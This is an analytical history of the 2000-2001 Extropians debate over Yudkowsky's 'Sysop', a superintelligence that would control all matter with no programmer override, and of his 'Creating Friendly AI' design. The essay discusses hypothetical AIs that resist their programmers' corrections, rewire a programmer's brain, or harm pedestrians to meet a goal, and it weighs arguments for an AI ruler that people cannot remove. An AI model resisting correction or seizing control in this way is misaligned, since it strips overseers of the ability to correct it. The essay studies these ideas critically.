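Yudkowsky and den Otter both wanted den Otter to get to upload, although only one of them thought it mattered. When they resumed the quarrel in March 2000, in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine could follow an instruction to give den Otter the opportunity.

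## A superintelligence as the world's system operator, 2000 to 2001

The instruction to let den Otter upload was part of a larger proposal. On 12 March 2000, in the first post of the thread *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky described a superintelligence that would let everyone become a Power and stop any of them from harming the rest. He called it the Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do there. In Bostrom's terms it would be a singleton. Yudkowsky gave up the idea 21 months later, after people had objected to it on most of the grounds usually raised against governments and on several that apply only to machines.

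### How the Sysop would work

Yudkowsky began by asking whether anybody could choose a superintelligence's goals. If some force pushes every sufficiently advanced mind towards the same goals, he argued, nobody can change that, and it doesn't matter whether the mind began as a human or a program. Otherwise, programmers can give a machine "momentum", a set of instructions it carries out "for lack of anything better to do". In December 1998 he had told Bostrom that imposed values would almost certainly lead to hell. He still opposed forcing a mind to act against its own conclusions, but he now had a plan in case it reached no conclusion about what was right.

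The Sysop's instructions would include offering den Otter the chance to upload and improve himself, and preventing the resulting "OtterMind" from harming others. To prevent such harm, the Sysop would have to remain more intelligent than the OtterMind and have either far stronger physical defences or, as Yudkowsky thought more likely, control of the OtterMind's access to the outside world. In that case the OtterMind would act only through a "Sysop API". An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests a program can make to the system it runs on. A word processor, for example, saves a file by sending a request to the operating system, which rejects the request if the file belongs to somebody else.

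Suppose that an upload named Anna wants to turn an asteroid she owns into a telescope. The Sysop checks that the asteroid is hers and that the work endangers nobody, and construction starts. Yudkowsky expected a permitted act like this to be as easy for her as if she were the Sysop herself. Now suppose that Anna tries to run a copy of her neighbour Ben on her own computer and torture it. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, the subscriber Gordon Worley (2001) quoted Yudkowsky as saying that "trying to violate citizenship rights will result in an API error". The Sysop blocks the request but does not take Anna's property or change her feelings about Ben.

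These two cases are easy, but if the telescope blocked Ben's view, or if Anna wanted to experiment on a program that might be conscious, the Sysop would have to decide what counts as harm and who counts as a person. Somebody still has to supply the definition of harm that the interface enforces.

### A treaty between people who distrust one another

Yudkowsky wanted to show that creating a Sysop was the right choice for a selfish person, for an altruist and for somebody who cared only about moral truth, and he did not ask den Otter to become less selfish. On 14 March he explained that he was trying to get all the major extropians and their organisations to agree on one course of action, because he thought more intelligent beings would do that in their place.

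Yudkowsky had set out the selfish case the day before. He asked den Otter to imagine that a thousand members of his group had uploaded and gone into space. They would all be safe if defence had an absolute advantage over attack, but Yudkowsky thought this extraordinarily unlikely. Otherwise they would fight until one of them owned everything. He thought this prize too small for the risk, since nobody can have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much matter. "You need a peace treaty," he wrote. None of the members could serve as judge, because nobody could inspect a human mind well enough to trust it. He argued that the clever thing would be to build a machine that kept them from harming one another and divided the resources equally, so they would end up building a Sysop anyway.

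A subscriber who posted as sayke asked, "what if i want to *be* said Pact?" Yudkowsky answered that neither he nor den Otter trusted sayke. "You're an agent, not a tool," he wrote. The Pact appealed to Yudkowsky because none of the parties would be in charge of it.

Yudkowsky put the chance that a Sysop would work at 30% or more, and the chance that uploading would work for any one person without a Sysop at no more than 0.1%. When den Otter asked where these numbers came from, he said he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". He got the 0.1% by dividing one victory among a thousand contestants. On 18 March he defended a range of 10% to 70% for the Sysop, arguing that anyone who gave a lower figure would be claiming knowledge that nobody had.

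But an estimate can be low because many things have to go right. For example, success might require the programmers to finish in time, choose good instructions and write them without a fatal mistake, and the instructions to survive the machine's changes to itself. If each of these has an independent 50% chance, the chance of success is about 6%. Den Otter nevertheless accepted the range as "reasonable enough" in a reply that Yudkowsky quoted on 26 March.

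The bargain also assumes that people care much more about their first share of the universe than about the rest of it. Yudkowsky asked whether den Otter would prefer a guaranteed six-billionth of the Solar System's mass or a one-in-six-billion chance at all of it. Den Otter chose the guaranteed share, though he thought the odds were unrealistic because he saw his true rivals as a small financial and technological elite. Both offers give the same amount of matter on average, so a person who prefers the guaranteed share is not trying to get as much as possible.

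Yudkowsky's own figures show how much depends on this. He compared a 10% to 70% chance of getting 10⁴⁷ particles under a Sysop with a chance of between one in a billion and one in a thousand of getting 10⁵⁶ by uploading. Even at the bottom of his range, uploading yields more particles on average:

10⁻⁹ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁴⁷

0.7 × 10⁴⁷ = 7 × 10⁴⁶

A mind that wanted as much matter as possible would therefore refuse the treaty. Den Otter said he was worried about threats, not the number of particles, so the offer suited him, but it might not suit everyone he would have to share the Solar System with.

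Den Otter preferred mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that had kept the nuclear powers from attacking one another. He argued that if it worked for "tribes of highly irrational monkeys", it should work for rational Powers. Yudkowsky gave a world of evenly matched Powers a 20% to 40% chance of being physically stable, but did not see how anyone could bring one about. As in 1999, he thought the uploads would not stay evenly matched. He expected the first one able to rewrite its own code to realize that somebody else might soon write a Sysop, and to hurry to write its own.

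This is a good reason to agree on a treaty before anybody has a lead, but it also explains why a leader might not bother with one. Yudkowsky expected to have the lead himself. He told sayke that leaving the planet would give protection from China, but added, "It will not protect you from me." He hoped for everyone's agreement but did not plan to wait for it.

Den Otter suggested that uploads might keep "mindless" Sysops that answered fully to them. Yudkowsky replied that anybody who could safely build such a servant could also build a safe protector of humanity, because the design was the same whomever the machine answered to. The same reasoning implies that a team able to build humanity's protector could also build its own servant, and outsiders would have to take the team's word for which one it was building.

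### Den Otter's objections

Den Otter wanted to know who would monitor the Sysop, and wrote on 13 March that a mind descended from a human design might contain flaws that eventually turned it into almost anything, "including a vicious death star". Nobody would be strong enough to stop it. Yudkowsky had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it because he thought the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of doing without it. An override would also have left a few people in control of the machine that controlled everybody else. "We'll just have to get it right the first time," he wrote, meaning that the design would have to tolerate mistakes. Den Otter concluded that the Sysop was therefore "God".

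Yudkowsky and den Otter also disagreed about how long the danger would last. Yudkowsky thought that if the Sysop didn't turn on people within the first few hours, they were safe forever. Den Otter answered that a few hours might be millions of years to the Sysop. He later called it "pretty much a mathematical certainty" that something would eventually go wrong. That is certain only if the risk does not fall fast enough. If the chance of failure is one in a million every year, the Sysop will almost certainly fail within a billion years. If the chance is 1% in the first hour and halves every hour after that, the total risk for all time is less than 2%. Yudkowsky expected the risk to fall because he thought that only a limited amount of reasoning is relevant to a mind's basic goals, and that the Sysop would soon finish it. But finishing that reasoning would not reduce the risk from a hidden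 flaw that only a new situation could trigger.

Den Otter proposed building three to ten Sysops and carrying out only the commands that a majority approved, as the Space Shuttle's computers did. Yudkowsky thought people trust committees because their members have different blind spots, whereas machines built to the same design would have the same ones. He preferred to build redundancy into a single mind by giving it different versions of its parts. However, voting does protect against a random fault in one machine, and machines of different designs might not share a mistake. Den Otter admitted that the Sysops might also fight each other.

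In his most political objection, den Otter compared a superintelligent system operator to a government that gave everyone a chip to monitor and correct their behaviour, so that nobody could intentionally harm anybody else. He expected most people on the list to be horrified by the chips, and asked why more intelligence would make the same coercion acceptable. Yudkowsky replied that the chips were unacceptable because they would be run by humans, who have evolved to be corruptible. He thought an all-knowing AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women.

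This addresses the fear that the people in charge would abuse the chips, but den Otter would have refused a chip even from honest people. He wrote that someone living under a Sysop could go everywhere but would carry a partial prison in his head, like the hero of *A Clockwork Orange*. He preferred a smaller territory where he was master. Yudkowsky told him to think of the Sysop as an operating system instead of an enemy. Den Otter replied that, as a Windows 95 user, he knew an operating system could also be an enemy.

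The comparison is inexact because the chip corrects a person, while the interface only blocks what the person tries to do. But if the person is an upload running on hardware the Sysop controls, this difference depends on the Sysop's restraint, since it could change their thoughts as easily as block their actions.

Den Otter also accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself. Yudkowsky had always held that only a superintelligence could find out what was right, but by building a machine that forbade harm, he was assuming that he already knew. Yudkowsky replied that his instructions were only suggestions, which would apply if the machine discovered no other motivation. In that case, he argued, there would be no objective standard by which a happy outcome for humans could be worse than any other.

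The reply removes the contradiction. It also improves on Yudkowsky's position of 1998, when he had treated every outcome as worthless if there was no moral truth. But it makes the treaty much less attractive to someone who wants to survive, because if the machine discovered a moral truth, it would follow that instead of its instructions. On 15 March Yudkowsky wrote that if he and den Otter were Minds, and an objective third Mind decided that they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide. Den Otter thought objective morality was about as likely as the tooth fairy, so he may not have minded this clause much. He was more worried that the Sysop would drop its instructions because of a glitch.

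### A temporary Sysop and a human one

Den Otter proposed instead that the machines upload everyone, bring them all to about the same level, and then shut themselves down or merge with the human minds. He would support even this only in a desperate situation, and he wanted Yudkowsky to delay the final steps until it was clear that uploading and escape into space would not work.

Yudkowsky had already considered a pause, in which the seed AI would stop improving itself just before it could discover an objective morality. It would then upload humanity, give people a couple of thousand millennia of subjective time to enjoy themselves, and resume improving itself. Only a few hours would pass in the outside world. But he did not think the AI would obey an instruction to pause. As long as it was unsure whether a moral truth existed, it would reason that one more improvement might settle the question,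 and he could find no flaw in that reasoning. He thought an instruction was stable only if the AI would reinvent it after somebody removed it.

By this standard, people could ask the Sysop only for what it would have decided to do anyway. A term limit would fail for the same reason as the pause if the Sysop expected people to fight once it was gone. The standard makes sense for a programmer who expects a machine to rewrite itself, but it also rules out many of the ways people restrain a ruler, since those exist for times when the ruler disagrees with the people.

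Yudkowsky objected to the delay as well. He said that about 150,000 people were dying every day, that a law against self-improving programs might stop the work, and that a hurried team might have to run untested software "with missiles on the way". If a Sysop would almost certainly become necessary, he argued, people should build one quickly and start it at once. Den Otter asked for the evidence that a Sysop was necessary and said he would go along with the plan if he found the evidence convincing.

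Another alternative was to keep the operating system but leave humans in charge of it. In September 2000 a subscriber, Alex Future Bokov, argued for an "Earthweb", a network of markets and reputations that would combine people's judgements. Bokov asked why it should be harder to enforce a human consensus than the will of one AI, if a "MatterOS" controlled the nanotechnology in either case. Yudkowsky replied on 19 September that no human designer could write a secure MatterOS. He said that people couldn't even make the restrictions on ordinary Java programs work, and that whoever first broke into a MatterOS would end up controlling the Solar System.

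Yudkowsky also thought that a MatterOS gave too much power to any group of humans, "even (or especially) an entire planetary group". He worried about stupidity as much as corruption, because benevolent people, himself included, were "just not that smart". He expected the first Earthweb to consist of six billion people shouting their prejudices. But a fallible team of unenhanced humans would still choose the Sysop's first instructions. In another post that month, he said that if he had to supply a complete set of instructions immediately, he would have to rely for a time on trustworthy humans. He expected that by the time the AI was finished, he would know enough to build the trustworthiness into it.

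### Objections to a Sysop that works

Yudkowsky often told his critics that they were imagining a human ruler, which is a good answer to the claim that power would corrupt the Sysop. Den Otter's fears about glitches and mutating goals need a different answer because they concern self-modifying programs, and a better design might prevent these problems. Other objections would remain even if the machine did exactly what its makers intended, and would apply equally to a perfect king.

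Worley raised one of them in March 2001. He complained that his machines would turn his matter into his computer, and the Sysop would then tell him what he could not do with it. He blamed most of history's problems on people who try to control resources that don't belong to them. He preferred living free at the risk of destruction to living safely in a cage, but added that either would be better than the present, which he compared to a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

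Worley's complaint is strongest for acts that affect nobody else, and the Sysop would permit those. It is much weaker for the copy of Ben, since few people think owning a computer entitles them to torture someone on it. In the difficult cases, the owner and the Sysop disagree about whether there is a victim. The Sysop would always win, and the owner could not appeal to anyone else.

Jim Fehlinger asked whether the users could agree unanimously to leave and "ditch the Sysop entity", and whether the Sysop might become unreliable over an eternity. Yudkowsky answered on 15 March 2001 that nobody would program the AI to be a Sysop. A Sysop, he said, was a Friendly superintelligence that had concluded that this arrangement was best. If the arrangement ever broke down badly enough, it would drop the role and people could leave. He did not say whether they could leave while the Sysop still thought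 the arrangement was working.

On 28 May 2001, in the thread *making microsingularities*, Samantha Atkins wrote that many people, including extropians, were uncomfortable with the idea of a Sysop "coming and saving us all". She found it "a little too pat and fraught with danger". She did not believe that anyone could, in the time Yudkowsky expected, build a seed AI that would rapidly become superintelligent and be both Friendly and wise. Even if she was wrong about that, she did not think that most of humanity would be happy with the arrangement or that it would necessarily be good for them.

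Yudkowsky replied within an hour, mostly about speed. He argued that slowing down would not help, because somebody would sooner or later build an unfriendly AI that refused to slow down. On power, he quoted his new design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which distinguished absolute physical power from absolute social power. A machine could have the ability to do anything to anyone and still never use it in a way that people found obnoxious. It argued that the only practical way to protect freedom among humans is to ensure that nobody has such power, because humans tend to abuse it, but that a mind without that tendency might not need the rule.

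The distinction is real, and someone who is never interfered with has a good deal of freedom. But Samantha Atkins had said that people would not be happy with the arrangement, and promising them that they would hardly notice it does not give them a say in whether to have it. In August she said she still had misgivings and was not sure the Sysop was a "valid and viable" solution. She feared most that people would act before they knew what they wanted to achieve.

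Robert Bradbury (2001), another regular on the list, wrote in *SciAm* that he would not want to live in a world managed by a Sysop "no matter how friendly". He attributed this to growing up in Massachusetts, next to New Hampshire, whose motto is "Live free or die". He thought the universe had enough matter and space for life with and without a Sysop, in separate security zones. This is the fairest compromise that anyone offered, but somebody would still have to guard the borders and decide whether people outside the Sysop's zone could build weapons to use against the people inside it.

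### Sandberg's enlightened despot

The main debate of August 2001 grew out of a thread about stem cells and libertarian societies. A subscriber who posted as Reason argued that a truly libertarian society could not exist, because someone would have to coerce people who tried to set up a different kind of society. Brian Atkins proposed the Sysop as a solution to this problem. Leitl said he preferred the Santa scenario, with "reindeer, elves, sleigh, and all". He raised more serious objections in 2002.

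On 3 August Brian Atkins explained that the scenario was "volition-based". People could live under any government or none, and nobody could step on anybody else's toes "unless they want their toes stepped on". He did not want to have to defend himself forever against everyone who had nanotechnology and AI. He thought a single "Blight", a murderous superintelligence in a novel by Vinge, would be enough to kill everyone. He asked what stable state was possible other than a Sysop or total death.

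Reason answered that the Sysop would have to use force against anyone who tried to dismantle it. Brian Atkins replied that only people who tried to coerce others would be coerced, and that people could still get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was the most Friendly thing to do. The Sysop would still make the decision, just as an absolute monarch decides whether to abdicate when subjects ask. When Reason compared the scenario to socialist central planning, Atkins insisted that it had "ZERO" to do with central planning. He was largely right, because the Sysop would not tell people what to produce.

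Sandberg took up the question that morning under a new heading, *Sysops and enlightened despots*. An enlightened despot is a ruler with absolute power who uses it for the good of the subjects. Sandberg argued that no such ruler can exist, because it would need accurate information about everybody's preferences. An AI in that role would have to process roughly as much information as the whole society does, which would make it a large part of the society and a source of much new information to monitor. Whenever anything else became more complex, the AI would have to grow too. Either it would limit everyone's growth, or the society would spend most of its resources monitoring itself.

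Max More had told transhumanists in 1991 that more computing power would not solve the planner's problem. Sandberg argued that it might not even help a ruler who had plenty of it, because the same technology makes the ruler's subjects harder to understand.

Brian Atkins replied that afternoon. He thought the Sysop only had to be as intelligent as the most intelligent being in its territory. It would have to analyse each new thing only once and could then store the "recipe". It could also place copies of itself wherever they were needed. Running it would be a stable background expense, like electricity or government.

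Which of them is right depends on how the Sysop has to look for harm. If it can judge each request separately, doubling the population doubles the number of requests, and monitoring takes the same share of the society's resources as before. If it has to look for plots between any two people, the work grows faster. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs and two thousand form 1,999,000, about four times as many. Checking for larger conspiracies makes the work grow faster still. Sandberg's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a planner, who has to know what everybody wants, than to a guard, who only has to spot attacks. But a guard who allows people to consent to harm also has to know what they want, at least in those cases.

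Sandberg's other argument rested on a theorem from the theory of computation that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do some particular thing. He expected that, similarly, no finite amount of computing could show whether some threats were dangerous or safe. A Sysop would have to either confine people to the small range of activities it could prove safe or let some unknown risks through. It might also run into a fatal threat during its own searches, and wipe everyone out because it had not allowed them to spread far enough apart.

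Brian Atkins asked for an example. He said that the Sysop could find out what anything did by simulating it, as long as the thing was no bigger than the Sysop. This misses the point, since a program that has done nothing wrong in a billion simulated steps may still do something wrong in the next one. He could have given a better answer based on the design. An operating system can refuse a program's request to delete somebody else's files without having predicted whether the program would ever make it. The Sysop's interface would likewise refuse any request that it could recognise as harmful when somebody made it. This would not help with a physics experiment whose result nobody could foresee, but a human government would have just as much trouble with that. Brian Atkins said that if the Sysop met something it couldn't handle, it would warn everyone it could.

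Both of Sandberg's arguments apply to any central guardian, whether machine or committee. He also questioned the proponents' case for a Sysop, which assumes that some technologies are immediately and totally devastating and can only be handled by keeping them in as few hands as possible. He thought both assumptions were debatable, and that presenting the Sysop as the only realistic alternative to global death was dangerous because people would stop looking for others.

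Sandberg's own alternative was an "eternally growing selforganised critical state", in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. The term comes from physics. If someone keeps dropping grains of sand on a pile, the pile settles by itself into a state where the next grain may move a few others or start a large avalanche. The comparison is less reassuring than he perhaps intended, because an avalanche occasionally runs from the top of the pile to the bottom, and countermeasures can emerge only if someone survives to develop them. His order is therefore safer than a Sysop if no single disaster can kill everyone. He had given reasons to question the assumption that one could, but not to reject it. He admitted that his picture was messy and hard to analyse, and thought that simple solutions had an unfair advantage because they were easy to state. He also remarked that a lot of this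 had already come up in *Extropy*'s discussion of nanarchy, which Brian Atkins did not think he had seen.

Brian Atkins compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which prevents certain things but does not limit what people build on top of it. This is a fair description of the services he wanted the Sysop to provide, but a poor one of how people would control it. Judges and officials enforce the Constitution, citizens can replace many of them, and enough legislators can amend it. The Sysop would contain the rules, interpret them and enforce them, and only the Sysop could amend them.

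He also said he was eager to find a better solution, but that "gambling" was not one. Surviving nuclear weapons so far did not mean people would survive once six billion individuals had much greater powers. It was reasonable to ask his critics for an alternative, since they too wanted to avoid extinction, but the lack of a good alternative doesn't make a Sysop more likely to work.

Bradbury did offer one, in a message that Brian Atkins quoted the same day. People already live among natural nanomachines that don't care whether humans survive, Bradbury wrote, and human immune systems deal with most of them. He added that dangerous concentrations of nanotechnology or AI would have to give off a lot of heat, so others could detect them. Atkins asked how he was supposed to design an immune system against something more intelligent than he was. He would have to keep upgrading his own mind just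 to stay alive. Detection helps only if the defenders can then destroy what they have found, so it still matters whether attack is easier than defence.

Bradbury conceded that his preferred future had no secure place for ordinary humans, because in a world that kept evolving upwards they would probably be judged an inefficient use of matter. Brian Atkins asked what would happen to the Amish, American religious communities that avoid much modern technology, and said he would not take part in a future in which everyone had to upgrade. His question about the Amish was the best argument anyone made for the Sysop in August, because it concerned people who could never defend themselves among many competing powers.

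### The withdrawal of December 2001

Brian Atkins told Sandberg that the Singularity Institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months before, and now used the phrase "Transition Guide". On SL4, the Australian writer Damien Broderick also suggested new names, first "Prefect", which amused him because it is an anagram of "perfect", and then "Monitor", "Custodian", "Protector" and "Steward". He thought "Steward" was the least offensive, but found the idea itself "rather offensive however it's parsed".

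In an SL4 reply that he forwarded to the Extropians list on 6 December 2001, Yudkowsky reluctantly accepted the name "Protector" but none of the others, because they suggested moral or political authority over people. He thought that humans have a phobia of minds, which is justified for human minds but not for minds in general, and that a superintelligence with no desire to boss anyone around could be as solid a safeguard as a law of physics.

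Worley's "Unix Scenario" was named after an operating system in which an account called "root" has permission to do everything. In his scenario, root was not a conscious process. The world would have rules that made it impossible to hurt people without their consent, but no ruler would be applying them. Yudkowsky thought people would fear this version less than the Sysop, but he also considered it less plausible. He also mentioned Michael Anissimov's idea that a superintelligence might have adjusted the laws of physics at the start. He asked whether it mattered, except to human psychology, what prevented people from hurting each other.

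Whether the Sysop is conscious makes at least two differences. First, a conscious ruler can change its mind, as Yudkowsky had told Fehlinger a Sysop would do if the arrangement failed. People might fear that ability, but it is also the reason to want a conscious ruler, because a fixed rule cannot correct a bad definition. An unconscious root could get stuck with too rigid a definition of "human", the danger Yudkowsky had described to Bostrom in 1998. Second, Worley's version gives people no ruler to resent, though somebody would still have written the rules, as with the nanarchy.

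In the same message Yudkowsky wrote that the Sysop was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and that the first Friendly superintelligence would decide whether it needed anything of the kind. He considered the scenario useful only because it showed that the danger of war between Powers had at least one comprehensible solution. In March 2000 he had spoken of Sysop instructions that programmers would write. By September he was calling the scenario a logical consequence that need not appear in the instructions, and by March 2001 he was calling it his prediction.

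Bradbury described the Sysop Scenario on the Extropians list as a world where people could evolve only if the "overlord(s)" were willing to grant favours. Yudkowsky replied that this assumed a ruler who behaved like a tribal chief, and asked when a law of physics had last decided to interfere with a falling rock. He told readers to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked" and "leave the Singularity blank", because a substantial minority of people, including some leading extropians, apparently could not understand the scenario. He also wrote, in capital letters, that it had nothing to do with the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI.

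Some critics had pictured a tribal chief, but Sandberg's arguments about information and undecidable threats did not depend on that picture, nor did Worley's complaint about property or Samantha Atkins's doubt that people would accept the arrangement. Yudkowsky withdrew the scenario without saying that any of the critics had been right. Later that morning Bradbury agreed that the name encouraged human prejudices and said he could comfortably consider an "intelligent substrate". He compared it to the Earth's biosphere, which he did not regard as entirely benign.

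On SL4 the next day, Jeff Bone wrote that "safe" was a subjective judgement, that there was always a trade-off between safety and liberty, and that it might be dangerous even to ask a Power to provide safety. He was replying to Brian Atkins, who had said that the institute was not trying to build a Sysop and that no one was "tasking a Power to do anything", since Powers would decide for themselves. Yet Yudkowsky intended to build the seed AI, and had predicted what it would probably decide. People who release a machine that they expect to take control of all matter are no less responsible for the result because they call it a prediction. And if the machine decided for itself, its decision would depend entirely on what it understood by "Friendly".

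## The 2001 design for a Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001, six months before he withdrew the Sysop. It defines an AI as Friendly if its actions benefit people and do not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky provisionally assumed that such an AI would try to fulfil people's requests and prevent any pain, death or alteration that they had not chosen. He spent little time on these details because he expected to get some of them wrong. Most of the document describes an AI that would learn morality from its programmers but could also find and correct their mistakes, so it would not simply carry out their wishes.

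He planned for bad conditions. He wrote that an investor in a toll bridge should assume half as many people as expected will use it, but the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks. He therefore assumed that the AI would become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that it could rewrite any part of itself, and that its programmers would make "fundamental philosophical errors".

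### Against fixed rules

Many people's first idea is to give an AI a rule such as "never kill a human". One difficulty is wording such orders. An AI asked to solve a famous mathematical problem might turn the Solar System into computers, killing everyone. When people add exceptions, critics find new loopholes. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody has this trouble with their own wishes. A woman who decides to cross the street does not pave it over or spend the rest of her life crossing it. He wanted the AI to share the understanding that produces a wish, rather than receive the wish as an order.

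An AI that treats its goals as correct by definition will also resist correction, for the reason Bostrom gave in his 2003 paper. If it has three such goals and its programmers try to remove one, it will predict that its future self would pursue only the other two, so it will refuse the change.

Yudkowsky also argued that code has no special authority over an AI that can rewrite itself. A line of code is evidence only that somebody once thought it was a good idea. If the AI would not start to crave ice cream because a programmer typed that it should, then writing the craving into its code would not work either. But this is true only of an AI that already regards its code this way, so programmers would have to build that attitude in. The AI with three fixed goals would keep them no matter who had written them.

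### Against human drives

Yudkowsky thought that most people feared the wrong things when they imagined an AI as a slave who might rebel or an ally who might turn traitor. He asked what would happen if somebody punched an AI in the nose. A person's hands form fists before he has had time to think, because the reflex to retaliate helped his ancestors. A young AI might decide to stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether the punch was useful and whether it should punch itself every so often. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to do damage, that he might do it again, and that hitting him back would discourage him.

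Yudkowsky explained selfishness in the same way. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, so it favours those who put themselves first. An AI whose programmers had not added this preference would have no selfish wishes to suppress and would not resent serving others. He also thought it would not flatter itself as humans do. When several equally able people want to lead a tribe, the one who honestly but wrongly believes he would do the best job can make the grandest promises without lying, so evolution favours that mistake. Yudkowsky thought this explained why well-meaning people misuse power, and it was one of his main reasons for trusting a machine more than a person.

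The argument is a good reason not to expect spite, but a machine can be dangerous without it. Yudkowsky's own example was a traffic-control AI that starts running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It does this because nobody has given it a reason to avoid them, not because it hates them. The AI with three fixed goals also resists its programmers without wanting freedom. Safety therefore depends on what the AI's goals are and on whether people can correct them.

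### Goals as estimates

Yudkowsky's design gave the AI Friendliness as its single top-level goal, or "supergoal". The AI would pursue everything else, including its own improvement, only as a means to that goal. It would have no final definition of Friendliness, only hypotheses that might be wrong or incomplete. Under what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, these hypotheses referred to something outside the AI. The programmers' statements were evidence about Friendliness, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature of a room.

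For example, suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has an 81% chance of being Friendly. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask the programmers questions and not to stop them from correcting it. If it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly after asking them and a 50% chance without asking, it should ask, whatever the answer may be.

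In one of Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogues, an AI concludes that its real goal is to make its programmer satisfied with its goals, and proposes to rewire his brain so that he will be. An AI with external reference semantics would gain nothing from this, because it is not trying to please its programmers, and changing what they say does not change what is Friendly.

### A typing error

Yudkowsky illustrated this kind of learning with an action, X, that the AI thinks has a 90% chance of being Friendly. He assumed that the AI expects a programmer to make the following statements with these probabilities:

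| | "X is Friendly" | "X is unFriendly" | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| If X is Friendly | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% |
| If X is unFriendly | 1% | 90% | 9% |

When the programmer types "X is Friendly", the chance that it is Friendly rises to:

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 99.86%

Now suppose, to take the example further, that the AI learns she made a typing error. If it learns only that she pasted in the wrong line, her statement is no longer evidence of anything, and the chance returns to 90%. If it learns that she meant to type "unFriendly" and left out the first two letters, it should use the probabilities for that statement instead:

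(0.9 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.1%

A machine that takes her first statement as final sets the chance at 100%. It cannot change that figure later, because the alternative has a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. It would go ahead with X and try to stop her from interfering. A machine that takes the latest statement as final would accept her correction, but it would also obey anyone else who used the keyboard.

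Even 99.86% may be too low to act on. If X would do a thousand times as much harm if it were unFriendly as good if it were Friendly, its expected value is negative:

0.9986 × 1 − 0.0014 × 1000 ≈ −0.4

The AI should then check again before it acts. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It accepts his correction, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. A more cautious version reasons that it would lose very little by waiting ten seconds, and asks him first.

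The AI gets the probabilities in the table from its programmers, at least early in its development. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular, since the AI trusts the programmers' statements partly because they say they are reliable. It can test their factual statements. If one in five of the things they call 99% certain turns out to be false, it will learn to read "99%" as "80%". He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate, and warned that an AI that caught them in a deliberate lie might come to doubt nearly everything they had taught it. Their moral statements are much harder to test. The AI can observe whether curiosity leads to discoveries, but it cannot run an experiment to find out whether X is Friendly. To judge how far to trust the programmers' moral statements, it has to know how they reach their moral conclusions.

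### Learning the reasons

Yudkowsky called anything that helps produce a person's moral judgements a "shaper". A shaper might be a principle, such as equality, or a more basic habit of thought, such as expecting a reason for treating one person differently from another. Under shaper/anchor semantics, the AI learns the shapers as well as the judgements.

He imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, but both want to minimise accidents. Suppose a Dexter builds a traffic-control AI. If it learns only his judgement that the right is better, it will send every car to the right. If it also learns that he wants to minimise accidents, it can study the accident figures, discover that the left is safer and send the cars there, correcting his judgement by his own values.

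An "anchor" marks a judgement whose reasons the programmers cannot fully explain. Suppose a programmer thinks an AI should never read people's private letters, but supports this with a bad argument. An AI without anchors might drop the rule as soon as it recognized that the argument was bad. With an anchor, the AI considers that she may have a good reason she has not put into words, and asks her questions to find out.

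Yudkowsky expected this method to make the programmers' own opinions matter less. When people have to justify themselves, they tend to give reasons that their listeners share, so he thought each further "Why?" would bring the AI closer to something common to all humans. He expected two AIs taught this way by different people to agree with each other much more than their teachers did. He gave no evidence for this, and the Dexters and Sinisters are an easy case because they already want the same thing. One person who keeps answering "Why?" may end with individual liberty and another with the will of God, and accident figures will not settle that disagreement.

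### When the source of the goals is flawed

An AI might also have learned its goals by a bad method, and Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics to deal with this. The AI would treat its whole goal system, including its code and its ways of judging goals, as the result of a chain of causes that began with people's intentions and could have gone wrong at any point.

His simplest example was an AI that is typing the word "friendly" when something inserts a stray "q" and produces "frqendly". The AI only has to see that the "q" was not part of the plan and delete it, without needing a theory of why the original word is better. He wanted it to treat a bug, radiation that alters its memory, or a badly designed goal system the same way. Programmers could begin teaching this with their own typing errors, for instance by entering "Fierndly" and then correcting it. They would go on to their factual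 mistakes, and eventually to flaws in their ways of thinking.

Yudkowsky hoped the AI could outgrow even his theory. If a later researcher wrote a document called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a better design and a completely different philosophy, the AI should be able to rebuild itself to match. It should also be able to agree with its programmers if they decided that causal validity semantics had been a mistake.

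The idea depends on a rule that effects cannot be more valid than their causes. A goal that comes from a typing error, for example, has no more authority than the error. But the programmers' values also have causes, which go back through evolution to simple chemistry. If nothing in the early universe had any moral validity, by this rule nothing that came later can have any. Yudkowsky saw this problem and suggested that the AI, like human philosophers, would have to judge each part of its philosophy by the whole, with a strong bias against principles that only justify themselves. He admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

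Others also found it hard to follow. In an SL4 reply of June 2002, Yudkowsky conceded that a practical example was "probably long overdue" and began one. In it, a programmer asks an AI named Aileen to notice what his stories of failed designs have in common. In every story, the programmer ends up horrified. The AI was supposed to treat such horror as a sign that something was wrong with its design, even if nobody could yet say what.

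### Programmer independence

Yudkowsky wanted every team that succeeded to end up with the same AI. He divided a person into three layers: the mental machinery that nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and the beliefs and memories that make up an individual personality. He thought the AI's morality should ultimately rest on the first two layers, not on anything peculiar to its programmers.

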